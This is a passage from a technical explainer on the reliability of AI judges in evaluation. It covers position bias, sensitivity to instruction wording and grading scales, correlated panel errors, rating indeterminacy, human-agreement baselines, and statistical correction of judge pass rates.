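Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge relies on position when it has little other basis for choosing. The preferred position was usually the one next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary when the article came after the summaries, and the first when the article came before them. A team could therefore reverse its judge's bias by moving the source document within the prompt.

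Allowing the judge to call two summaries equal, and asking it to assess them criterion by criterion first, reduced order disagreements by 44% to 65%. Part of this reduction comes from the judge picking a winner less often, since a pair it calls equal in both orders doesn't count as a disagreement. Calling a pair equal is reasonable if the summaries are equally good.

Verdicts that change in a swap test also tend to be less accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports results for four judges on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with reference verdicts. The judges matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their choice stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47% to 51% of those where it changed, about the rate expected from guessing.

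Position bias differs greatly between judges. Among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, one position won between 50.2% and 69.2% of the time, depending on the judge. If a team always puts the new prompt's reply first, the bias favours or penalises that prompt in every comparison. Randomising the order turns the bias into noise, which partly averages out over many pairs.

### Wording of the instructions

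A criterion such as "clear" leaves the judge to decide how clear a response must be to pass, and a different word can change that threshold. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt asks whether a response is understandable and another asks whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. A borderline response may pass one and fail the other, even though most people would treat them as the same question.

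After subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the instructions reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the response people preferred and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Coherence was the only one of these tasks with five possible grades, which gives a judge more chances to differ. But coherence still showed the largest effect after they reduced the grades to two categories, so the number of grades does not fully explain the difference. No independent reviewer checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing, so some of the disagreement may reflect small differences in meaning.

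Subasic and colleagues had annotators rate how far pairs of their prompts asked for the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. Five AI judges then graded the same material under five wordings at a temperature close to 0. Agreement across wordings, measured by a form of kappa for several sets of grades, averaged 0.69 for whether an answer was faithful to the evidence, 0.28 for the overall quality of a response from 1 to 10, and 0.26 for whether a reply in a conversation was good. When the wording stayed the same, the judges' agreement was 0.89. Ten people who graded under the same varied wordings reached 0.80 overall, so rewording affected the judges much more than the people.

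No single wording matched human ratings most closely on every dataset, and the differences were tiny. Averaging the grades from all five wordings worked better. On three datasets, it raised the correlation with human ratings to about 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the standard wording. Some of that gain may come from repeated grading, because Subasic and colleagues did not test averaging five grades from a single wording.

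A judge's verdicts can also change too little when the wording changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how judges use rubrics, reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the responses unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for responses from one model and 32.2% for those from another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some of them may have been faulty. Even so, the result suggests that stable verdicts under rewording don't prove that a judge is applying the rubric.

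### The grading scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether grades stay proportional when the scale changes, so that a 4 out of 5 becomes an 8 out of 10. Twelve graduate students and six language models graded 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They could all use fractions, so a shorter scale did not force coarser grades. Li and colleagues then used the intraclass correlation to compare the average human grade for each item with the average model grade.

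| Scale | All items | MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | STS-B (similarity of two sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.905 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 | 0.878 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 | 0.928 |

Overall, agreement with people was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on 0 to 10. But 0 to 10 was the best scale for MT-Bench, and 0 to 100 was best for STS-B. The best scale also varied between judges. Mistral 7B agreed with people most closely on the 0 to 100 scale, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst on it.

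These results only weakly support using a 0 to 5 scale everywhere. Its lead over 0 to 100 is only 0.013, and 25 items per benchmark are too few to settle small differences. The human graders used the same scales as the models and also agreed with each other least on 0 to 10, so the low figure for that scale may come partly from their disagreement.

Grades on different scales are not interchangeable for subjective qualities. After conversion to a common range, each model's grades on the three scales agreed closely for recognising toxic text (average intraclass correlation 0.949) but less closely for MT-Bench answers (0.740). The models ran at a temperature of 1, so sampling noise accounts for some of this gap. Li and colleagues suggest that on ambiguous tasks the scale can change how a model applies the rubric, as well as which numbers it uses.

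### Separate grades and direct comparisons

A judge may give one response a higher grade but prefer the other when it compares them directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, looked for such conflicts in 10,800 pairs of responses. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and grades from 1 to 5, the grades conflicted with the direct comparisons on 23.32% of pairs. As well as such reversals, this figure includes pairs where the grades were equal but the judge preferred one response, and pairs where the grades differed but the judge called a tie.

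Coarse grades cause some of these conflicts because they discard information. Two responses can have the same most likely grade, as the two short stories did earlier, even though the judge rates one higher on average. A direct comparison may reveal this difference.

The *TrustJudge* method has the judge grade on a 100-point scale, averages the possible grades weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. This reduced the conflict rate from 23.32% to 14.89% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 27.95% to 22.60% for GPT-4o. Most of Llama's improvement came from weighting the original five grades by their probabilities, which alone lowered its conflict rate to 17.08%.

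Direct comparisons can also conflict. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Or it may call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 15.22% of groups of five responses contained at least one such conflict. Wang, Song and colleagues reduced this to 4.40% by adding the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders and choosing the most probable outcome.

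The remaining conflicts between grades and comparisons suggest that rounding is not the only cause. A reply with no delivery date may look complete until the judge sees it beside one that gives a date. Switching between grades and comparisons will therefore probably change some verdicts, even with a very precise judge.

### The number of rules

Rubrics tend to grow as teams discover new problems, and adding rules can change how a judge applies the existing ones. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Six judges checked 500 conversations against each rule separately and against the complete list.

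A parent asked an AI whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI said it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it checked only that rule. Given all 57 rules, it found no violation and noted at most "a minor concern" about a missing disclaimer, as Liao and colleagues show on the project's website.

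Liao and colleagues count a judge as inconsistent when its verdict on a whole list of rules differs from the strictest verdict it gives when checking each rule separately. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Some of this increase could come from mistakes accumulating across the separate checks. If each check had a 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation, 57 independent checks would produce at least one such mistake in 68% of conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷), even if the longer list had no effect on the judge.

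Comparing one rule at a time avoids this problem, and it also suggests that judges are more lenient when given the full list. Depending on the judge, results for 65% to 79% of the rules changed by a statistically significant amount when the full list was used, and for nearly all of these rules the judge found fewer violations. But the study had no correct answers to compare with, and many of the largest changes concerned rules of style, such as being warm or concise, where a judge that considers only one rule may be too strict.

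Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. The overall verdicts nearly always followed from the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same response, so the inconsistency came from how the judges read individual rules, not from how they combined the verdicts.

Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B to make its overall verdicts match its separate ones, and inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules without changing the judge also helped. The two best rewritten lists stated which rules take priority and added exemptions. They made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations newly consistent, and only 4.0% newly inconsistent.

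### A new judge version

When a provider replaces a judge model, the average grade may rise because the new judge recognises quality better or because it is more generous. The average alone isn't enough to tell which. A stricter judge can just as easily make the system being graded seem to have got worse.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether upgrading a judge makes it more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They used four datasets with human labels: difficult pairs of answers designed to mislead judges (LLMBar), general pairs (PandaLM), pairs from a public voting site (Chatbot Arena) and technical answers graded on three levels (Judge's Verdict).

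Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a gain that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both gains were between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, one on Chatbot Arena and the other on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax upgrade produced a significant gain. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% versus 77.9%).

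A MiniMax upgrade could still change a team's results. Some of the datasets were too small to detect modest gains, and equally accurate judges can reach different verdicts. Two judges that each get 85% of pairs right could disagree on as many as 30% of them if they make their mistakes on different pairs. The audit also didn't measure how far an upgrade moves an average grade on a scale of 1 to 5, which a team tracking its system over time would need to know.

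### Panels of judges

Combining the votes of several judges works well if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. When Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is:

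effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

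Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel also provided only about two effective votes on RewardBench's response pairs. A panel may still be useful to a team that has no human labels and so can't tell which judge is best. But a unanimous verdict from the nine judges is much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

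### When a new rubric lowers every grade

Suppose the support team rewords its rubric, and the new wording lowers every grade by exactly 0.2 points even though the replies haven't changed.

| | Original rubric | Reworded rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| New prompt | 4.10 | 3.90 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |

As with a generous judge, the team can still compare the prompts but can't rely on a fixed threshold. If the team ships only prompts that average at least 4.0, the new prompt passes under the original rubric but fails under the reworded one.

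A comparison with last month's score is also misleading. If the old prompt scored 4.00 last month under the original rubric and the new prompt scores 3.90 this month under the reworded one, a gain of 0.10 looks like a loss of 0.10.

As with an updated judge model, the team can fix this by grading last month's replies again. Under the reworded rubric they average 3.80, which the team can fairly compare with 3.90. Regrading also shows that the rewording moved the grades by 0.20, so an equivalent threshold would now be 3.80. The same method works for a new scale, as long as the shift is the same for both prompts.

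Grades rarely shift by the same amount for every reply. A judge that gives only whole-number grades can't lower each one by 0.2, but the average can still fall by 0.2 if one reply in five loses a whole point. The comparison between prompts then depends on which replies lose it. For example, the reworded rubric might lower short replies by 0.1 on average and long ones by 0.3. If the old prompt produces only short replies and the new one only long replies, the old prompt's average falls from 4.00 to 3.90 and the new one's from 4.10 to 3.80, so the old prompt now looks better.

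Subasic and colleagues ranked four systems under five wordings. On one set of everyday conversations, the ranking was the same every time. On questions with factual reference answers, the systems' positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. Individual grades, however, were more stable for factual correctness than for general response quality. How stable a ranking is also depends on how far apart the systems are, because even a small change in grades can reorder nearly equal systems if it affects them unequally.

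*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore treats a substantially rewritten judge prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. So the support team would need to grade the replies from both prompts under both rubrics before relying on the 0.10.

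## Responses that deserve more than one grade

Some responses have more than one reasonable grade, so a change in grade is not always a mistake. Suppose a customer writes that a birthday present hasn't arrived. The support reply apologises warmly, explains over four paragraphs what may have happened to the parcel, and gives the new delivery date in the last line. The judge's rubric is a scale from 1 to 5 for how good the reply is. The reply deserves a 5 if "good" means reassuring, but a 3 if it means efficient, because the customer has to read to the end to find the date. A sensible person could defend either grade, so a judge that grades the reply twenty times and returns ten 5s and ten 3s may not be faulty.

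Grading is indeterminate when a rubric allows more than one reasonable grade for an item. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this indeterminacy to ambiguity and vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous when it leaves out context, such as whether a customer wanted comfort or just a date, and vague when it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "good".

### Is the judge malfunctioning?

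Noise can change the grade even when only one grade is defensible. If the rubric requires a 1 for any reply with a wrong delivery date, an occasional 2 for such a reply is an error. Indeterminacy comes from the rubric and the item, so it can exist even if the grades never vary. A judge might give the warm reply a 5 every time, even though a 3 would be just as reasonable.

Disagreement between people is also distinct from indeterminacy. Two people may disagree because one misread the reply, or agree on an indeterminate item because both happened to think of reassurance first. One person grading alone can notice that either grade would be acceptable.

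To find out why the judge alternates between 3 and 5, the team can write two versions of the rubric, one defining "good" as reassuring and the other as efficient, and have the judge grade the reply twenty times under each. If it gives nearly all 5s under one version and nearly all 3s under the other, the original rubric caused the variation and the judge is working properly. If it still alternates under both, the cause is noise or something else the rubric leaves open, such as how long is too long.

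The result may fall in between. Ten 3s and ten 5s have a standard deviation of 1 point. If that falls to 0.5 under each version, the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, so the choice of reading accounts for roughly three quarters of the original variance. The team should also check that the two versions produce different grades. If both produce a steady 5, the longer instructions have made the judge more consistent, but the two readings don't explain the original 3s.

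Haldar and Hockenmaier leave open whether the unstable grades they found come from the limits of the models or from a poorly defined task. They did not compare the judges' repeatability on subjective tasks with their repeatability on more objective ones.

### How far people agree

Human graders also disagree about subjective qualities. In SummEval, three experts and five crowd workers graded each summary. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated Krippendorff's alpha among the experts as 0.798 for consistency with the article, 0.588 for fluency and 0.398 for relevance. An expert can check consistency against the article, but relevance depends on which points a reader considers important.

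The crowd workers agreed with each other moderately on all four qualities, with alphas between 0.48 and 0.51, but alpha between experts and crowd workers never exceeded 0.247. The two groups seem to have applied different standards, since carelessness alone would probably have reduced agreement within each group too.

Some disagreement can be removed. SummEval reports a kappa of 0.413 among the experts after a first round of grading and 0.713 after a second. The experts agreed more after the second round, but they may not have agreed on the standard a reader would want.

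On the MT-Bench conversations, alpha between people was only 0.478, although raw agreement was 82.7%. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the gap to chance agreement. It probably also arises because they measured raw agreement against the majority vote, which presumably includes the rater's own vote. That would help explain why their raw agreement is so much higher than the 63% Zheng and colleagues found between experts.

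Humour is an even clearer case. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people rate AI models, some raters graded how funny they found invented acronyms. The study notes that reasonable people often disagree about how funny an acronym is. In its image-generation task, by contrast, raters had a target picture to compare with.

None of these figures separates indeterminacy from noise in the human grades. Separating them would require the same people to grade the same items again, and Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks lack such data.

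### A yardstick, but not a ceiling

When graders disagree, even a person would not score perfectly against the majority verdict, as Omar, Dror and colleagues note in *AltRA-Test* (2026), a study of when an AI judge can replace a human grader. The best achievable score depends on the task, so a judge's score means little without human scores on the same items for comparison.

On MT-Bench, Qwen3's alpha with people was 0.426, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is close to the 0.478 that people reached with each other. A team that required the conventional 0.8 would have to reject the human graders along with the judge. Comparing judges with the level of human agreement still distinguishes good ones from bad ones, since Llama 3.1 reached only 0.239.

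A judge can also agree with people more closely than those people agree with each other. Suppose each person gives the group's usual verdict on a pass-or-fail item 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then give the same verdict 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The table shows the results for a judge that always gives the usual verdict, and so agrees with each person 80% of the time.

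| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another person | 68.0% |
| Judge with one person | 80.0% |
| A fourth person with the majority of three | 73.8% |
| Judge with the majority of three | 89.6% |

The judge exceeds 68% because it lacks the individual variation that makes people disagree. The table also shows why a team has to measure the judge and human raters in the same way. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports the average correlation between pairs of raters next to the judge's correlation with the consensus of all three. This favours the judge, because a consensus is steadier than any one rater's grades. The fair human figure to compare with the judge's 89.6% is 73.8%.

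### One answer or every reasonable answer

Most checks of an AI judge against human raters use forced choice, in which each rater must pick one grade even when two seem reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters to mark every grade they consider reasonable. They call these grades a response set.

Suppose the question is whether a support reply is dismissive. Of the raters, 20% would accept only Yes, 50% would accept only No, and 30% would accept both. Forced choice makes that last 30% pick one answer, so:

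share answering Yes = share accepting only Yes + (share accepting both × probability of choosing Yes when both are acceptable)

If people who find both Yes and No acceptable always choose No, 20% of all the people asked answer Yes. Suppose that a judge, over many gradings, accepts the same answers in the same proportions but always chooses Yes when both are acceptable. It answers Yes 50% of the time. The forced-choice results differ by 30 percentage points, although the response sets are identical.

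The opposite can happen too. In the table, judge A is the one just described. Judge B never finds both answers acceptable.

| | Only Yes | Only No | Both | Answers Yes under forced choice | Accepts Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Judge B matches people perfectly under forced choice, so a standard check would select it. But suppose the team wants a manager to review any reply that at least 40% of people could reasonably call dismissive. This reply qualifies because 50% accept Yes. Judge A would send it for review, but judge B would not.

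Guerdan and colleagues' model generalises this to any number of grades. A matrix, F, contains the probability of each forced answer given each response set. If θ is the distribution of response sets and O the distribution of forced answers, then:

O = Fθ

They prove that, even if raters make no errors, θ can be recovered from O only when the task is fully specified, meaning that each possible response set contains exactly one option. In the Yes-or-No example, the three unknown shares add up to 100%, which leaves two numbers to find, but forced choice gives only one number, the share answering Yes. The people's shares and judge B's both produce 20%, as do infinitely many other combinations. More raters would measure the 20% more precisely but wouldn't show which combination produced it.

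A team can often avoid the problem by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option, or a tie option for comparisons. A rater who accepts both answers then has a single correct choice.

### Choosing a judge under forced choice

Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect with nine commercial models on 11 grading tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, coherence, factual consistency and toxicity. The models graded each item ten times under forced choice and ten times when told to mark every reasonable answer.

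The judges differed in how they handled indeterminate items. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For the people in the dismissive-reply example, this share is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. For the fluency of SummEval summaries, the share ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

They then selected the best judge according to each measure of agreement with people, and tested how well it decided which outputs to filter out and estimated how many outputs have a given property. Judges selected using forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. On SummEval fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best by one forced-choice measure, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Selecting GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the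 error in that estimate.

The 31% is a worst case, and forced choice sometimes selected the right judge. In one task, where judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, Cohen's kappa and the estimation job favoured the same judge. The size of the loss also depends on simulated data, because the human datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many people would have accepted a second answer, and varied that share over the range they had seen in the judges. When the share was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole distribution of answers instead of just the majority verdict, did almost as well as response sets.

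The evidence that judges resolve indeterminate items differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that a typical team loses much by ignoring this. Checking takes fairly little data, however. With only 100 ratings collected in both formats, the method selected judges nearly as good as those it selected with complete information. The method works only for scales with separate options, and it assumes that raters with the same response set for an item choose between the options with the same probabilities.

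### Comparing the judge with a left-out person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with individual people instead of a single correct grade. The test checks whether the judge matches a group of graders as well as a member of that group does. It needs at least three people, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The procedure leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it compares how closely the judge's grade and the left-out person's grade match the remaining people's grades. It then calculates the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge.

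Because AI judges are much cheaper than people, the test subtracts a margin from the person's share, of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained graders and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge beats that person if its share is higher than this reduced share by a statistically significant amount, after correcting for multiple tests. It passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose Anna and Ben give the warm reply a 5 and Carla gives it a 3. For numerical grades, the test measures distance as the root mean squared difference. A judge that gives a 3 ties with all three people, so taking Carla's reading does not count against it. A judge that gives a 5 ties with Anna and Ben and beats Carla.

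A judge that gives a 4 beats all three, even though nobody chose that grade. If Anna is left out, for example, a 4 is one point from both Ben's 5 and Carla's 3, while Anna's 5 matches Ben's but is two points from Carla's. This follows from a theorem in the same study that the ideal judge gives the mean when grades are numbers and the majority verdict when they are categories. The mean is useful for estimating an average score, but a 4 doesn't describe either reading of the reply.

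Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied between qualities within a dataset. When the models graded emotional support for queer young people, all of them passed on sensitivity, but on four of the other nine qualities none passed.

No model passed on MT-Bench. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict on 68% of items, while two experts matched each other on 66%, yet it did not beat any expert on the full dataset. This is weak evidence that it judged worse than the experts, because each item had only 2.05 expert verdicts on average, and leaving one out usually left just one person to compare with. Calderon and colleagues recommend against using only two graders because a single remaining person can't show a consensus.

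A judge can also pass even though its grades correlate only weakly with people's. People gave 89% of SummEval summaries the top grade for consistency. Mistral 7B passed for consistency because it gave the top grade about as often, but the correlation between its grades and people's across the dataset was only 0.12.

Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the original test, developed a version that works when different people grade different items. It draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the judge's grade and recalculates alpha for the panel. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha can be as low as 0.56.

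The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, 95 passed (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the panel agreed more closely after the judge replaced a person, which confirms that the level of agreement among people is not an upper limit.

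Higher agreement doesn't always mean better grades, but it largely did for one set of images with known correct labels. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The test becomes uninformative when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. People choosing between generated images reached an alpha of only 0.12. A judge can also pass by following the majority's reading and ignoring everyone else's. If most graders take "good" to mean reassuring, a pass doesn't show that the judge can recognise an efficient reply.

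### A release decision still needs one answer

A team can still decide whether to ship a new prompt or keep the old one when a judge returns a response set such as "3 or 5". It can calculate the result under each reading and then decide how much each reading matters.

Suppose 40 of the new prompt's 200 replies are warm but long, and each deserves a 5 if judged on reassurance or a 3 if judged on efficiency. The other 160 replies get the same grades either way, for a total of 660 points. The old prompt's replies are short and plain, and average 4.00 either way.

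| Reading of "good" | Old prompt | New prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 4.00 | 4.30 | +0.30 |
| Efficient | 4.00 | 3.90 | −0.10 |
| Judge alternates evenly | 4.00 | 4.10 | +0.10 |

The judge's gain of 0.10 weights the two readings equally only because the judge happened to alternate evenly between them. 4.10 is the right average if the company values both equally, but if its customers mainly want quick answers, the new prompt is worse than the old one.

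If reassurance has weight w and efficiency has weight 1 − w, the new prompt averages 4.30w + 3.90(1 − w), which exceeds 4.00 whenever w is above 0.25. The team can therefore ship the new prompt without settling the exact weights, as long as it is confident that reassurance accounts for more than a quarter of what makes a reply good. It should decide how much reassurance matters before it sees the grades, because afterwards it could justify either decision by picking weights that support it.

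## How judge errors push an average score up or down

A judge's random errors cancel out over a large test set when the grades are numbers and the errors average zero, for example when a judge is as likely to give a 3 as a 5 to a reply that deserves a 4. People often wrongly assume that random errors always cancel.

Even random errors can shift the average of pass-or-fail grades, because the judge can get each reply wrong in only one direction, by failing a good one or passing a bad one. Suppose 160 of 200 support replies are good, and the judge gets a random 10% of each kind wrong. It fails 16 good replies and passes 4 bad ones, so the pass rate is 74% instead of 80%. With 2,000 replies and the same share of good ones, it would still be about 74%. The errors cancel only when wrong passes and wrong failures are equally common, which for this judge happens when half of the replies are good.

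If these mistakes are noise, a majority vote of three gradings raises the expected pass rate to 78.3%. If the judge misreads the same 20 replies every time, the pass rate stays at 74%.

Numerical grades have a similar problem at the ends of the scale, since a reply that deserves a 5 out of 5 can only get the right grade or one that is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a judge that favoured the middle of a six-point scale, from Strong Reject to Strong Accept. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved one of the top two grades, but the judge gave those grades to only about 200. The average grade stayed at 3.55 because errors at the top offset errors at the bottom. In a test set of mostly excellent responses, there would be too few errors at the bottom to offset those at the top, and the average would be too low.

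### The error equation

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a pass-or-fail judge is right. Sensitivity (q1) is the share of truly good responses that it passes, and specificity (q0) is the share of truly bad responses that it fails. A response is "truly good" if human graders would pass it, though this definition needs more care when they disagree.

If θ is the true share of good responses, the judge correctly passes θq1 of all responses and wrongly passes (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Adding the two gives:

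expected pass rate = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 100 of 200 replies are good, this judge passes 90 good replies and 30 bad ones, so it reports that 60% are good when the true share is 50%. If 190 are good, it passes 171 good replies and 3 bad ones, so it reports 87% when the true share is 95%.

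| True share of good responses | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 95% | 87% |
| 100% | 90% |

Suppose a judge correctly fails a share q0 of bad outputs and correctly passes a share q1 of good ones. Its score is right on average only when the true pass rate is (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). With q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, that is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The judge overrates systems whose true pass rate is below 75%, because wrong passes outnumber wrong failures, and underrates systems above 75%, where the reverse is true.

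The crossing point can be anywhere, depending on which mistake the judge makes more often. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) had judges decide whether code patches from 35 AI agents fixed a software issue, and compared the verdicts with test results. Across the agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted a median of 65.7% of the failed patches and rejected a median of 9.6% of the working ones. A judge with exactly those rates would overrate every system whose true success rate is below 87%. For GPT-6 Sol, the medians were 40.0% and 22.2%, which puts the crossing point at 64%.

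### Why improvements look smaller

The multiplier in the equation, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If a judge has the same error rates for two systems, the constant 1 − q0 cancels when a team subtracts one score from the other:

expected difference = J × true difference

With J at 0.6, a true rise from 80% to 90% reads as a rise from 78% to 84%. A smaller difference takes more data to detect. When each version answers its own set of questions, the number of responses needed per version is approximately:

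n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With perfect grading, the team needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196 responses per version. With this judge, it needs 7.84 × 0.306 / 0.0036, or about 666. If the team uses this judge on only 200 responses per version, its chance of detecting the improvement drops from about 80% to about a third.

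The difference shrinks in this simple way only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions. Suppose the new prompt's replies are no better than the old ones, with 80% good in each case, but the new ones are more polished, and the judge's specificity on them is 0.5 instead of 0.7. The pass rate rises from 78% to 82%. Li writes the general case as:

expected difference = J_old × true difference + δ

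δ = (change in q1) × θ_new − (change in q0) × (1 − θ_new)

When the versions are close in quality, δ can easily be larger than the true difference and reverse the sign of the measured difference.

Li measured this on 20 pairs of successive agent versions, using three judges and 250 software issues. All three judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents. Averaged over the 60 combinations of judge and pair, unequal error rates favoured the newer version by 6.8 points. Shrinkage worked in the opposite direction, reducing the net error to 2.8 points. One update to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the share of solved issues almost unchanged (−0.4 points), but GPT-6 Sol's grades showed a gain of 9.6 points. These results are for code, and support replies may not follow the same pattern. They do show that a judge's error rates can change even when its model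 and instructions stay the same.

### Correcting the pass rate

A team that knows its judge's error rates can solve the error equation for the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For an observed 84%, this gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 90%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests that misdiagnose some people. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges and estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have graded.

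The estimates of q1 and q0 are uncertain too, and the confidence interval has to include that uncertainty. Apart from small adjustments for limited samples, the standard error is:

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m₀ + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m₁] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In this formula, p is the observed rate, n the number of responses in the test, θ the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of bad and good responses in the calibration set. Dividing by J widens the interval, and a weak judge can make it too wide to use.

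Suppose the judge passes 84% of 200 replies, and the calibration set has 100 good and 100 bad replies. The 95% interval for the corrected rate is about 78% to 100%. If we ignore the judge's errors, the interval is 79% to 89%, which excludes the true rate of 90%.

Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide when the observed pass rate is 30% and the test set is very large. This case is unusually easy because the judge would pass 30% of the responses even from a system that never gave a good one. The corrected rate is therefore 0, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because a rate can't be negative. If the observed pass rate is 50%, the standard-error formula gives nearly 900 labels for the same width.

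Choosing how many good and bad responses to label for calibration can narrow the interval somewhat. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling at least ten of each first, then dividing the remaining labels according to which error rate adds more uncertainty. For the judge above, their rule assigns about 150 of 200 labels to good responses and 50 to bad ones. With a very large test set, this narrows the interval from about ±9 points to ±7.5. The team has to find enough responses of each kind, which is difficult when bad ones are rare.

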